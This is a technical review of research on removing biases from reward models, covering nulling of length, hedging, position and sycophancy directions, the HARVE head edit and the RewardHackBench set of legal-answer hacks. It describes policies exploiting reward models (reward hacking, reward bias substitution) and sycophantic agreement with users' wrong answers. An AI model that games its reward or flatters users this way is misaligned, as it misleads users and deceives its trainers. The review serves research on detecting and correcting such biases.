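On RewardBench 2, nulling the hedging direction changed which response a reward model preferred in 257 cases. A judge model rated the uncertainty of each response from 1 to 10, without knowing which one was preferred before nulling. The responses preferred before nulling averaged 2.40, and those preferred afterwards averaged 3.29. The direction therefore affects how the reward model scores hedging in ordinary responses, not only the stock phrase in the pairs.

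### The right strength for confidence

In a related experiment on stated confidence, Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each right answer and recorded which version the reward model scored highest. They then measured the correlation between the top-scoring label and whether the model could pick out the right answer without labels. The correlation is high if the model favours "high" only when it can pick out the right answer, and near zero if it always favours "high".

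They built a direction for each of the three levels and nulled them together at different strengths:

| Reward model | No nulling | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | −0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

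Full nulling doubled the correlation in Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it by more than half in the two models based on Llama. Those two had the highest correlations before nulling, so their confidence directions probably carried real information about the models' knowledge, as in the second numerical example above. Removing half of the component kept that information in both models and raised the correlation in AllenAI-Llama-8B above its original value.

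At α = 1.5, the component along each direction changes sign and shrinks to half its original size, and the correlation nearly disappears in every model that had one. No single strength suits all five models, so a developer would need questions with known answers to choose a strength for each.

### Position

Fein and colleagues measured position bias by moving the right answer among options A to D and calculating the standard deviation of the four accuracies. The standard deviation is zero if position makes no difference. On GSM8K questions it was 27.7 points for DeBERTa, which strongly favoured the last option, and 7.6 to 17.2 for the other four models.

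They nulled a set of directions for the four positions rather than a single direction. The spread fell to 4.3 points in DeBERTa and from 10.8 to 7.9 in AllenAI-Llama-8B. It fell only from 17.2 to 16.0 in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B and did not fall in Skywork-Llama-8B. Results were similarly mixed when the prompt listed the options in a sentence. The gap between listing the right answer first and listing it last fell from 37.2 points to 8.7 in DeBERTa, but only from 24.3 to 19.1 in Skywork-Llama-8B.

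The small effects are puzzling because position is easy to read in some of these models. In Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, a linear classifier could tell where the answer was with an AUC of 0.889. Removing one direction lowered this to 0.511, about chance level, but the bias remained. Position may affect the network before the last layer, for example by making it worse at comparing an option with the question. The last layer would then contain a poorer judgement of that option, which subtracting a position signal there could not repair.

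### Accuracy and the size of the rewards

Nulling hardly affected general accuracy. On RewardBench 2, nulling the length direction lowered the five models' average accuracy from 70.1% to 69.3%. Nulling the hedging direction left it at 70.1%, and nulling several biases at once lowered it to 69.3%. Among the four newer models, accuracy fell most for AllenAI-Llama-8B, from 79.8% to 77.9%.

Fein and colleagues confirmed with a formal test that accuracy had dropped by less than five points. But only about five points separate the top five models on the benchmark's leaderboard, so a model could pass this test and still fall substantially in rank. The small measured changes in accuracy are better evidence than the test that little was lost.

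Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so it doesn't measure the size of the rewards. In one of the Skywork models, nulling the hedging direction shrank the average reward gap between chosen and rejected responses from 20.2 to 5.2, while accuracy barely changed. The head must have had a large component along that direction.

The size of the rewards matters in reinforcement learning because of the drift penalty. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues note in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) that halving every reward has the same effect on the optimal policy as doubling that penalty. If the Skywork model's rewards had all shrunk in proportion, the penalty would in effect be nearly four times as strong. A developer who compared policies trained before and after nulling without rescaling the rewards could mistake weaker training for less bias.

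### Choosing among 64 responses

Best-of-N sampling is closer to real use because the reward model selects from responses that a policy wrote. Fein and colleagues had a small language model write 64 responses to each prompt. For AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, they built a new length direction from the two longest and two shortest responses to each of 293 prompts, and tested it on 512 other prompts.

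Among responses to the same prompt, nulling reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.10 to 0.04. A judge model compared the responses selected before and after nulling, with a statistical correction for length. The new selections won 51.5% to 54.4% of comparisons in four reward models, but only 46.2% in AllenAI-Llama-8B. That model had given shorter responses slightly higher scores, and nulling weakened the correlation from −0.061 to −0.011. This mild bias towards shorter responses may have improved its selections, or the direction may have carried other useful information.

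On GSM8K, the average accuracy of the selected answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Almost all of the gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%, while none of the other four reward models changed by more than 0.2 points. Removing a length bias from a good reward model therefore made little difference to how often it selected a correct solution.

Nulling did better than a method from Huang and colleagues that corrects the scores themselves. Their method fits a smooth curve for how reward varies with length across all prompts, then subtracts it. On AlpacaEval, this cut the correlation over the pooled responses from 0.316 to 0.037, but the average size of the correlation within individual prompts rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The within-prompt correlation is the relevant one because best-of-N only compares responses to the same prompt.

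None of these tests checked whether the selected responses had become more sycophantic or more confident. Lamparth and colleagues show why that matters, using a simple length penalty instead of nulling. They trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model and subtracted up to 0.08 from the reward for every token. Average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, but the policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Policies trained without the penalty stayed close to the starting model on both measures, so the penalty caused the change. It further reduced the reward for caveats, which add tokens and which the reward model already scored low.

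They call this pattern *reward bias substitution*: removing one bias pushes the policy towards another that is correlated with it. They also prove that no benchmark of fixed responses can rule it out. They construct four starting policies and keep the reward model, the edit and the benchmark data the same, so every benchmark result is identical. Yet the edit succeeds with the first policy, succeeds but increases another bias with the second, only replaces one bias with another with the third, and lowers true quality without any replacement with the fourth. The RewardBench 2 results above therefore can't show that a bias has been permanently removed. Showing that requires measuring several biases at once in the responses that a policy produces under the edited reward model.

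### Iterative nullspace projection

Nulling one direction might leave traces of a bias along others. To look for them, Fein and colleagues used *iterative nullspace projection*, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues introduced in *Null It Out* (2020). The method trains a linear classifier to separate two groups of activations, nulls the direction of its weights, and repeats on what remains until no classifier does better than guessing. The more rounds this takes, the more directions seem to encode the difference between the groups.

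Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of their method to remove gender from a set of word vectors. A linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small non-linear network could still predict it with 85% accuracy. The method thus removes only what a linear classifier can use. This matters less in the last layer of a reward model, because the reward head is also linear.

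Fein and colleagues report the AUC before and after removing one direction. The table gives the range over the five reward models.

| Contrast | AUC before | AUC after one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Long or concise | 0.837–1.000 | 0.509–0.770 |
| Hedged or direct | 0.812–1.000 | 0.516–0.561 |
| Position of the answer | 0.642–0.935 | 0.511–0.539 |
| Style of a particular model | 0.659–0.850 | 0.534–0.621 |
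| Agreement with a wrong or a right user | 0.491–0.771 | 0.378–0.534 |

Removing a single direction for length lowered the AUC in AllenAI-Llama-8B from 0.996 to 0.509, so that direction contained practically all the information about length that a linear classifier could use. In Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, the AUC fell only from 1.000 to 0.770. Fein and colleagues suggest that the smaller model represents length along several directions.

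Another possible explanation is that this test removes the classifier's direction rather than the difference in means. In the earlier two-coordinate example, hacked and good responses differed on average by (2, 0), and the best classifier's direction was (0.71, −0.71), with an AUC of 0.92. Removing that direction leaves only the direction (0.71, 0.71). The groups still differ along it by 1.41 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.58, so a second classifier would have an AUC of 0.74. Removing the difference in means instead leaves only the second coordinate, where the groups do not differ, so the AUC is 0.5. The groups differed along only one line, and the second direction appeared because the first classifier's weights did not point along that line.

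For a contrast between two groups, one direction is always enough to remove the linear information from the examples used to find it. *LEACE* (2023) proves that the groups have equal averages exactly when no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess on any of the usual training losses. Removing the direction of the difference in means makes the averages equal.

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, confirmed this in practice for gender in word vectors. One projection along the difference in means achieved what took iterative nullspace projection 10 to 15 rounds, and it disturbed the neighbourhoods of other words less. The need for many rounds is therefore weak evidence that a property occupies many dimensions.

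*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that equal averages do not guarantee an AUC of 0.5. For example, if one group has projections of −1, −1 and 2 and the other has 0, 0 and 0, both average zero, but the second group ranks higher in six of the nine pairs, for an AUC of 0.67. An AUC that remains slightly above chance may therefore reflect a difference in the shape of the two distributions.

### Agreement with the user

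Sycophancy was the clearest failure. Fein and colleagues added a suggestion to the prompt, such as "I think the answer is …", which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. On questions that a reward model could answer unaided, it should never prefer the user's wrong suggestion, but the five models preferred it between 24% (Skywork-Qwen-8B) and 63% (DeBERTa) of the time.

They built the agreement direction from pairs in which the response either repeated the user's suggestion or gave another answer, and then removed it. In Skywork-Qwen-8B on BigBench, harmful agreement (switching from a right answer to the user's wrong one) fell from 36.5% to 16.0%. Helpful agreement (switching from a wrong answer to the user's right one) fell from 57.0% to 16.8%.

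Across all 20 combinations of reward model and dataset, harmful agreement fell from 44% to 38% on average, while helpful agreement fell from 51% to 27%. In the worst case, AllenAI-Llama-8B on GSM8K, helpful agreement fell from 96.3% to 27.6% and harmful agreement rose from 75.6% to 88.7%.

Part of this trade-off follows from how the rates are defined. Helpful agreement counts only questions that the reward model gets wrong by itself. A reward model that ignored the user's suggestion completely would score zero on both measures.

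Fein and colleagues offer two competing explanations. In discussing their iterative test, they write that the results are consistent with "redundant or multi-pathway encoding", meaning that the reward model represents sycophancy in several places and nulling one leaves the others. In the caption to the same results, they conclude that harmful and helpful agreement share a common direction. The last row of the table above, which compares the two kinds of agreement, supports the second explanation. If both move the activation the same way, a classifier should separate them poorly, and in four of the five models the AUC was between 0.491 and 0.613.

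The nulling results also mostly favour a shared direction. Removing one direction roughly halved helpful agreement on average, but it should have changed little if agreement had many redundant pathways. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) likewise found that a difference-in-means direction in a text-generating model captured agreement in general.

But a shared direction can't be the whole explanation, because most of the harmful agreement remained. The user's suggestion may also change how earlier layers process the answers, so that a wrong answer is already represented as better by the last layer. The case in which harmful agreement rose is hard to explain by a shared direction alone. The AUCs below 0.5 in the last row, one as low as 0.378, are more likely noise than a sign of several pathways, since a classifier with real information should not rank new examples backwards.

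Even if the reward model can tell right answers from wrong ones, a classifier might have trouble separating the two kinds of agreement. The reward model learned to compare responses to the same prompt, but the classifier receives single activations from many different questions and cannot make that comparison.

### Labelling agreement by whether it is warranted

An earlier study ran into the same problem and changed the labels. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a linear probe inside a reward model and subtracted its output S from the reward R:

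R′ = R − λS

They first used survey questions without a right answer and labelled every agreement with the user as sycophantic. The probe learned to penalise all agreement, including agreement that the Earth is round. They therefore added questions about whether a film review was positive or negative and labelled a response as sycophantic only if the user and the assistant were both wrong. Two further sets of open-ended examples brought the total to about 400. A probe on a middle layer reached 94% accuracy on test examples.

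A probe with such labels can distinguish sycophancy from warranted agreement, which an agreement direction can't. Suppose one coordinate is 1 when the response agrees with the user and another is 1 when the response is correct. Subtracting the second from the first gives 1 for wrong agreement, 0 for right agreement and −1 for right disagreement. Penalising this quantity would discourage sycophancy without penalising warranted agreement, though partly by adding reward for correctness. This works only if the layer represents correctness in a form that a linear probe can detect across different questions, and a middle layer may do this better than the last one.

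Papadatos and Freedman then had a policy write up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems, after the user said they liked or disliked the poem. When the original reward model, UltraRM, selected the comment, choosing from more comments made the feedback follow the user's opinion more, but with the modified reward it made the feedback follow that opinion less. A second reward model, Starling-RM, reduced sycophancy even without the modification, and reduced it further with the modification. Feedback on a poem has no right answer, so the test does not show whether the modified reward still favored agreeing with users who were right.

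### Model style and the meaning of low complexity

Fein and colleagues also found that reward models respond to the writing style of particular language models. They took 4,800 responses to real users' prompts and calculated how probable each was under ten language models. They measured how closely a response matched one model's style by how much more probable it was under that model than it typically was under the other nine, then correlated this measure with the reward.

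The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in size, but some were larger. All five reward models gave higher scores to text in the style of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 in DeBERTa to 0.37 in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. Squaring the largest correlation suggests that style accounts for about 14% of the variation in that model's ranking of responses. Not all of this is necessarily bias, since Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct may assign higher probability to better answers. A policy trained against such a reward model might still earn reward by imitating that style.

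They classify length, hedging and position as *low-complexity* biases, which a simple linear correction can reduce, and sycophancy and style as *high-complexity* biases, in which the unwanted signal is entangled with useful ones. They say the classification describes "which biases yield to a linear first-order fix", so saying that nulling works on hedging because hedging is a low-complexity bias would be circular.

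The iterative test is meant to avoid this circularity by using only the activations, not the scores. In most of the models, a linear classifier could read length and hedging almost perfectly, so the directions for these two biases aren't merely an artefact of averaging. But the test doesn't support the boundary between the two classes very well. Style was about as readable as position in some models, and after one direction was removed, the AUC for style was close to chance in four of the five models, much as it was for hedging. By that measure, style is closer to one-dimensional than length is. The case for calling style complex rests mainly on the argument that it is mixed up with content, not on a failed attempt to null it.

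The sycophancy classifier also had a different kind of task from the others. It had to tell unwarranted agreement from warranted agreement, while the length classifier only had to tell long answers from short ones. The equivalent task for length would be to tell padding from useful detail, which might be just as difficult. A classifier that only had to tell agreement from disagreement might have done as well as the length classifier.

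Nulling worked best when the contrast pairs nearly isolated what the developer wanted to remove, such as a stock phrase expressing doubt. The agreement pairs could not do this because they did not distinguish warranted from unwarranted agreement.

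## Reward-model failures that take several directions to remove

A reward model can have several weaknesses at once, and a direction that corrects one may do nothing for another. In *HARVE*, Liu and colleagues therefore build a separate direction for each kind of hack that a reward model handles badly, and remove them all together. After this edit, reward models chose the good response over a targeted hack much more often. Liu and colleagues conclude that reward hacking occupies a subspace of several dimensions, but they did not compare the subspace with a single direction.

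### Thirteen kinds of hack

The paper's benchmark, RewardHackBench, has 1,203 pairs of responses, each with one good response and one flawed one. Of these, 419 come from LLMBar, an existing benchmark, and the other 784 answer questions about law, policy or compliance. For those 784, two attorneys drafted or revised the questions and good responses, GPT-5-mini rewrote each good response to add one flaw, and three law students reviewed the results. In one pair, about a tenant facing eviction, the flawed response gives much the same advice but cites an invented court decision. The rewrites average only 1% more words than the originals, so length can't explain much of the difference in score.

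The table gives the range, over eight reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, of how often a model preferred the good response.

| Kind of hack | Flaw | Good response preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up sources | Cites invented cases | 34–98 |
| Legalese padding | Adds legal jargon without substance | 61–87 |
| Citation inflation | Adds citations that don't support the point | 46–96 |
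| Missing elements | Omits part of a legal test | 46–79 |
| Burden inversion | Puts the burden of proof on the wrong party | 87–100 |
| User-aligned reasoning | Bends the reasoning towards what the user wants | 51–99 |
| Safety disclaimers | Gives disclaimers in place of an answer | 64–99 |
| Hedge stripping | Drops appropriate caveats | 21–77 |
| Neighbour drift | Answers a similar but different prompt | 45–90 |
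| Instruction drift | Follows an altered instruction | 43–96 |
| Confident errors | States falsehoods fluently | 62–81 |
| Subtle errors | Hides a flaw beneath polished writing | 88–95 |
| Crafted distractors | Reads well but ignores the instruction | 43–87 |

The weaknesses vary by model. The smallest model failed on invented cases about two-thirds of the time and the largest almost never, but the largest did worse than the smallest on legalese padding. A developer therefore can't assume that the hacks found in one reward model need correcting in another.

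### Directions from the pairs that fool the model

For each reward model, Liu and colleagues target the three or four legal kinds on which it does worst in a training set of about 20 pairs per kind. Missing elements and hedge stripping were among the targets for all eight models. For each targeted kind, they keep only the *fooled* pairs, in which the reward model scores the hacked response higher. The direction v_k for kind k is the average of h_hacked − h_good over those pairs, scaled to length 1.

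The directions for all the targeted kinds span a subspace. If P is the matrix that keeps only the part of a vector lying in that subspace, the edited reward head is

w′ = w − αPw

The edit leaves the rest of the network unchanged and requires no training.

In 17 of the 31 combinations of model and targeted kind, the average shift over all training pairs lowered the score, because the model usually penalised the hack. Nulling an ordinary difference in means would have removed that useful penalty. Selecting fooled pairs avoids this by capturing what the model rewards when it gets a pair wrong.

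However, the selection also makes one of the paper's findings partly circular. The average cosine between the head and the shift rose from −0.05 over all pairs to 0.24 over fooled pairs, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that fooled pairs isolate the rewarded direction better. But the difference within each fooled pair has a positive dot product with the head by definition, so the average difference must have one too. Even if the differences were random and spread evenly over 100 dimensions, the average of nine selected this way would have a cosine of about 0.23 with the head. Over 4,000 dimensions, it would be about 0.04. Real activations probably lie in between, so it is unclear how much of the 0.24 comes from selection.

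The directions are also likely to be imprecise, because each comes from only 3 to 20 fooled pairs, and Braun and colleagues found that difference-in-means vectors built from so few examples vary widely. The results on separate test pairs are therefore better evidence that the directions contain something real than the cosines are.

### Editing the head is the same as nulling

At the last layer, HARVE performs the same operation as the nulling used by Fein and colleagues, who remove directions from the activation:

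w · (h − αPh) = w · h − α(Pw · h) = (w − αPw) · h

The first step works because projecting either vector before taking the dot product gives the same number. The two methods differ only in how they choose the directions, how many they remove and how strongly.

The algebra also has a less obvious consequence. Let q be the vector Pw scaled to length 1. Then

w − αPw = w − α(w · q)q

so removing a whole subspace from the head has exactly the same effect on every score as removing the single direction q. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for studying reward models, treats the head's weight vector as the natural axis for interpreting one. Here, the part of that axis inside the hacking subspace is the only part that the edit can change.

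In the earlier example of a bias towards confidence, a confident tone shifted the activation by (3, 0) on medical questions and by (0, 4) on legal ones, and the head was (0.4, 0.3). If we add a third coordinate for correctness, with a weight of 1, removing the span of the two shifts changes the head from (0.4, 0.3, 1) to (0, 0, 1), so the score depends only on correctness. Removing the single direction (0.8, 0.6, 0) gives the same result. Removing the average of the two shifts left an error of 0.34 on both kinds of question. One direction is therefore enough to remove both biases, but finding it requires knowing the two shifts separately.

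A linear score never depends on more than one direction, so the success of a subspace edit can't show that the score depends on hacking through several dimensions. It can show that a developer needs several contrasts to find that direction, but only if the edit is compared with removing a single direction built by pooling all the fooled pairs. Liu and colleagues did not make that comparison.

### What the edit improved

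The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which each model preferred the good response, before and after the edit. The fine-tuned column shows the better of two fine-tuning baselines.

| Reward model | α | Targeted kinds | Targeted kinds, fine-tuned | Untargeted kinds | RM-Bench, Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 (0.6B) | 1.25 | 53.2 → 85.5 | 58.4 | 73.1 → 77.5 | 56.9 → 62.0 |
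| InternLM2 (1.8B) | 1.10 | 58.9 → 78.9 | 62.5 | 74.2 → 75.4 | 59.6 → 59.5 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 (3B) | 1.25 | 46.5 → 82.9 | 54.3 | 84.8 → 84.4 | 53.0 → 56.6 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2 (3B) | 1.25 | 75.1 → 92.4 | 76.9 | 85.5 → 86.5 | 69.4 → 70.9 |
| RM-Mistral (7B) | 2.50 | 67.9 → 90.3 | 84.5 | 72.3 → 76.5 | 44.4 → 65.1 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 (8B) | 1.75 | 57.5 → 87.0 | 71.5 | 75.7 → 76.6 | 50.5 → 54.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1 (8B) | 1.10 | 65.9 → 84.4 | 73.6 | 91.2 → 89.6 | 54.7 → 61.2 |
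| InternLM2 (20B) | 1.60 | 73.2 → 88.4 | 75.4 | 82.8 → 80.9 | 62.7 → 63.8 |
| Mean | | 62.3 → 86.2 | 69.6 | 79.9 → 80.9 | 56.4 → 61.7 |

Several of the paper's summary figures don't match these results. Liu and colleagues report an average gain of 21.1 points on targeted kinds, a lead of 13.7 points over fine-tuning, and a gain of 2.4 points on RM-Bench, but the figures in the table are 24.0, 16.6 and 5.3. All three reported figures understate the method's success. The paper's claim that untargeted kinds improved in all eight models overstates it, because they got worse in three. Fine-tuning improved them in all eight, by 2.2 points on average compared with 1.0 for HARVE.

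The lead over fine-tuning on targeted kinds is large, but the fine-tuning was light. The better baseline used 157 benchmark pairs and 785 general ones, for about 180 updates at a learning rate low for this kind of training. It changed accuracy on RM-Bench by no more than 0.6 points in six of the eight models. Liu and colleagues also tuned the strength of their edit for each model but used one fixed recipe for fine-tuning. *BIASREDUCER*, which shares three authors with *HARVE*, compares a different set of head edits with fine-tuning on augmented data. On average, the edits improved accuracy more on all three benchmarks, but fine-tuning did better on one benchmark for two of the five reward models. Head editing therefore seems competitive with fine-tuning, though neither study shows how well a carefully tuned training run would do.

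### Strengths above one

The chosen strength exceeds 1 in every model. Because each v_k lies inside the removed subspace,

w′ · v_k = (1 − α)(w · v_k)

At α = 1, movement along v_k no longer changes the head's reward. Movement that used to raise the reward by one point lowers it by 0.25 points at α = 1.25, and by 1.5 points at α = 2.5, the value used for RM-Mistral. The edited models therefore penalise the features of successful hacks.

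Raising α above 1 helps on the benchmark because at α = 1 the hacked responses' advantage is exactly zero only on average across the fooled training pairs. In many individual pairs the hacked response may still score higher, and a larger α corrects more of these. But the same penalty applies wherever the features occur, including in good responses. A model that penalises missing caveats, for example, might mark down a direct answer that needs none. In Fein and colleagues' confidence experiment, a strength of 1.5 destroyed useful information, and HARVE's evaluation has no measure that would detect similar harm.

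The results on *RM-Bench* (2024) are inconclusive because a model can gain on the benchmark's Hard pairs by penalising detail and formatting. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that a reward model judging substance should score highly on the Easy, Normal and Hard pairs alike, but Liu and colleagues report only the Hard scores. They also considered RM-Bench results when choosing α, so the benchmark wasn't an independent test.

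The results by subject suggest caution too. Accuracy on Hard chat pairs rose by 16.7 points on average, but mathematics accuracy rose by only 2.9. For GRM-Llama-3.2, chat accuracy rose from 31.8% to 64.3% while mathematics accuracy fell from 36.2% to 28.9%. *BIASREDUCER* has a clearer case of a benchmark that favours overcorrection, Arena-StyleConflict, in which people preferred the shorter response in every pair. For one reward model, completely removing the length direction raised accuracy by 4.0 points, and a stronger edit that reversed the effect of length raised it by 16.4.

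The edit can also change the scale of the rewards. In the smaller InternLM2 model, the direction for user-aligned reasoning has a cosine of about 0.7 with the head, so removing it takes away almost half of the head's squared length. This could shrink the reward gaps, as Fein and colleagues' hedging edit did in one model.

### Splitting each direction into style and a remainder

Liu and colleagues built a style direction to find out what their hacking directions contain. They took good responses of kinds they had not targeted and subtracted the average activation of the shortest quarter from that of the longest. The hacking directions had an average cosine of 0.40 with this style direction, ranging from 0.17 in the larger InternLM2 model to 0.65 in the smaller one. Among the matched pairs, the projection on the style direction correlated at only 0.20 with the difference in token count. They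 therefore interpret the style direction as a mixture of elaboration, vocabulary and confident tone, not just length.

They then split each hacking direction into the part along the style direction and a remainder at right angles to it, and removed the pieces separately:

| Removed from the head | Targeted kinds (points) | Untargeted kinds (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Style direction | −0.8 | +0.1 |
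| Remainders | +5.3 | +0.7 |
| Whole hacking directions | +16.7 | +2.1 |

The whole directions did much better than the two pieces combined. Liu and colleagues infer that reward hacking "arises from jointly interacting residual-stream directions". (The residual stream is the running vector that each layer of the network adds to.)

But directions can't interact in a linear head, because the contributions of style and the remainder to the score add up. Two aspects of the experiment could still produce the pattern in the table.

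One is that the table counts wins. Suppose that the first coordinate is style and the second is the remainder. A hacked response differs from the good one by (3, 4), so the whole hacking direction is (0.6, 0.8), and the head is (0.4, 0.3). At α = 1.25, the three edits have these effects:

| Direction removed | Reduction in the hacked response's advantage | Advantage left | Preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|
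| None | 0 | 2.4 | Hacked |
| Style, (1, 0) | 1.5 | 0.9 | Hacked |
| Remainder, (0, 1) | 1.5 | 0.9 | Hacked |
| Whole direction, (0.6, 0.8) | 3.0 | −0.6 | Good |

The reductions add up exactly (1.5 + 1.5 = 3.0), but a count of wins would show no benefit from removing either piece alone and complete success from removing the whole direction.

The other feature is that removing a combined direction is a different operation from removing its parts. Write the hacking direction as v = cs + ku, where s is the style direction, u is the remainder scaled to length 1, and c and k are their shares. If a hacked response differs from the good one by Δ, removing v at α = 1 reduces its advantage by

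(w · v)(v · Δ) = c²(w · s)(s · Δ) + k²(w · u)(u · Δ) + ck[(w · s)(u · Δ) + (w · u)(s · Δ)]

Removing s or u alone never produces the terms in square brackets. In the example, if a pair differs only in the remainder, by (0, 4), removing the style direction changes nothing and removing the remainder reduces the advantage by 1.2, but removing the whole direction reduces it by 1.54. The additional 0.34 comes from the geometry of projection, so it can arise even if the network computes the two coordinates independently.

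Both explanations predict that the surplus grows with the overlap between the hacking directions and style. If they barely overlap, the remainder is almost the whole direction, so removing either should have nearly the same effect. The results broadly fit this prediction. In the larger InternLM2 model, where the overlap is smallest, removing the two pieces separately gained 0.4 and 8.3 points and removing the whole directions gained 8.7, so there was no surplus. In the smaller InternLM2 model, where the overlap is largest, removing style lost 15.4 points and removing the remainders gained 3.9, yet removing the whole directions gained 19.6. Across the eight models, the correlation between surplus and overlap is about 0.8. Eight models are too few to be sure, but these figures can be explained without an interaction.

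Style and hack-specific features might still interact in earlier layers, where the network is non-linear. Testing that would require interventions in those layers. The experiment does show that the hacking directions contain more than style, because removing style alone produced no gain on average.

### How many directions hacking needs

Liu and colleagues built one direction for each kind of failure they targeted, so their subspace has three or four dimensions regardless of how the network represents those failures. They discard a dimension only if the directions are almost exactly linearly dependent. Even if all the kinds shared one true direction, noise from the handful of pairs would make the estimated directions differ enough to keep every dimension.

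The paper and its appendices don't report the cosines between the directions for different kinds of failure, which would be the most direct check for shared structure. The cosines with style set some limits, because two directions close to a third can't be far apart. In the smaller InternLM2 model, the directions for missing elements and user-aligned reasoning have cosines of 0.79 and 0.84 with style, or angles of 38° and 33°. They are therefore at most 71° apart, with a cosine of at least 0.33, which is a large overlap in a space of 2,048 dimensions. In RM-Mistral, no cosine with style exceeds 0.25, so the directions could be almost perpendicular. The amount of shared structure may well depend on the reward model.

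The untargeted kinds provide better evidence that hacks differ. If one common direction caused most failures, removing it should have helped with all 13 kinds. The edit corrected an average of 64% of the errors on targeted kinds, but only about 5% of those on untargeted ones. Accuracy on off-topic responses rose by 5.7 points on average, even though no off-topic pairs were used to find the directions, while accuracy on the three kinds in which polish hides errors fell by 1.1 points. A reward model may also fail on an untargeted pair because it doesn't detect the mistake, in which case there is no rewarded hacking feature to remove.

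The *BIASREDUCER* experiments varied the number of directions. Liu and colleagues had one direction for each of seven attributes, ranked the directions for each dataset without using the preference labels, and combined up to a set number of edits. The table shows the accuracy gain in percentage points, averaged across five reward models.

| Maximum number of edits | RM-Bench, Hard pairs | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
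|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2 | 15.7 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 17.7 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 7.7 | 18.5 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 8.3 | 18.0 | 6.9 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 17.4 | 7.1 |

The first direction provided most of the gain on every benchmark, and directions beyond the second added little. But the first direction was not the same for every benchmark, and no single attribute's direction worked well on all of them. When the attribute that worked best on the original preference data was used for all the benchmarks, the gains were 6.6, 10.1 and 1.0 points. These benchmarks mostly test length, formatting and tone, so the result may not extend to hacks such as omitting part of a legal test.

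A single direction built from all the fooled pairs in RewardHackBench could still do better than any of the seven. The obvious test is to tune its strength in the same way and compare it with the subspace on the same test pairs. Leaving each kind out of the pool in turn would show how much the kinds share.

Nobody has reported training a policy with a HARVE-edited reward model, so it isn't known whether the edit would reduce hacking by a policy. The hacks in RewardHackBench are flaws that GPT-5-mini added on request, and a policy under pressure to earn reward could find others, particularly if a reversed preference gives it something new to exploit. The closest evidence comes from *BIASREDUCER*, in which the edited reward model also reduced unwanted behaviour in a second policy, Llama-3.2-3B. After training with the original reward model, a judge model found sycophancy in 11% of this policy's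 responses and unnecessary verbosity in 70%. After training with the edited one, the figures were 3% and 55%. Quality was almost identical, at 4.02 out of 10 with the original and 4.01 with the edited model. The test used only 100 prompts and 80 rounds of training, and a longer run would give the policy more opportunity to find flaws the edit missed.

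## Whether sycophancy has a direction of its own

Nulling worked worse on sycophancy than on any other bias in reward models because it removed more helpful agreement than harmful agreement. A direction specific to sycophancy might avoid this, but findings from text-generating models conflict on whether one exists. The studies also define sycophancy differently, as agreeing with a false claim, flattering the user, or giving up a correct answer when challenged.

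### Agreeing with true and false claims

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compared three behaviours. *Sycophantic agreement* means repeating a user's false claim, such as that 18 − 12 is 5. *Genuine agreement* means repeating a user's true claim, and *sycophantic praise* means flattering the user whatever the answer. The questions covered arithmetic and simple facts. To avoid mistaking ignorance for sycophancy, they kept only questions that the model answered correctly in at least 80% of 50 attempts without a suggested answer.

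The direction for each behaviour was the difference between the mean activation for responses that showed it and the mean for all the others, measured at the end of the response. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement had a cosine of about 0.99. By layer 25 the cosine had fallen to about 0.07, and each direction identified its own behaviour with an AUC above 0.97. The direction for praise was nearly perpendicular to both throughout. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

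The AUC depended heavily on token position. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, it averaged 0.98 over two datasets at the last token and 0.62 two tokens earlier.

Steering was also selective. In Qwen3-30B, adding the direction for sycophantic agreement changed the rate of that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over layers, and changed the rate of the most affected other behaviour by 1.0 point. Steering remained selective when the directions for the other two behaviours were removed first.

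Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the three behaviours have distinct representations. For agreement, however, a network with no special feature for sycophancy could give the same results. The earlier example, with one coordinate for agreement with the user and another for correctness, shows how:

| Response | Activation | Projection on (0.71, −0.71) | Projection on (0.71, 0.71) |
|---|---|---|---|
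| Sycophantic agreement | (1, 0) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Genuine agreement | (1, 1) | 0 | 1.41 |
| Correct disagreement | (0, 1) | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| Incorrect disagreement | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

If all four kinds are equally common, the difference in means points along (0.71, −0.71) for sycophantic agreement and (0.71, 0.71) for genuine agreement. These directions are perpendicular, and the matching behaviour scores highest of the four along each. In early layers, where the network has not yet computed whether the answer is correct, the second coordinate would be missing and the two directions would coincide.

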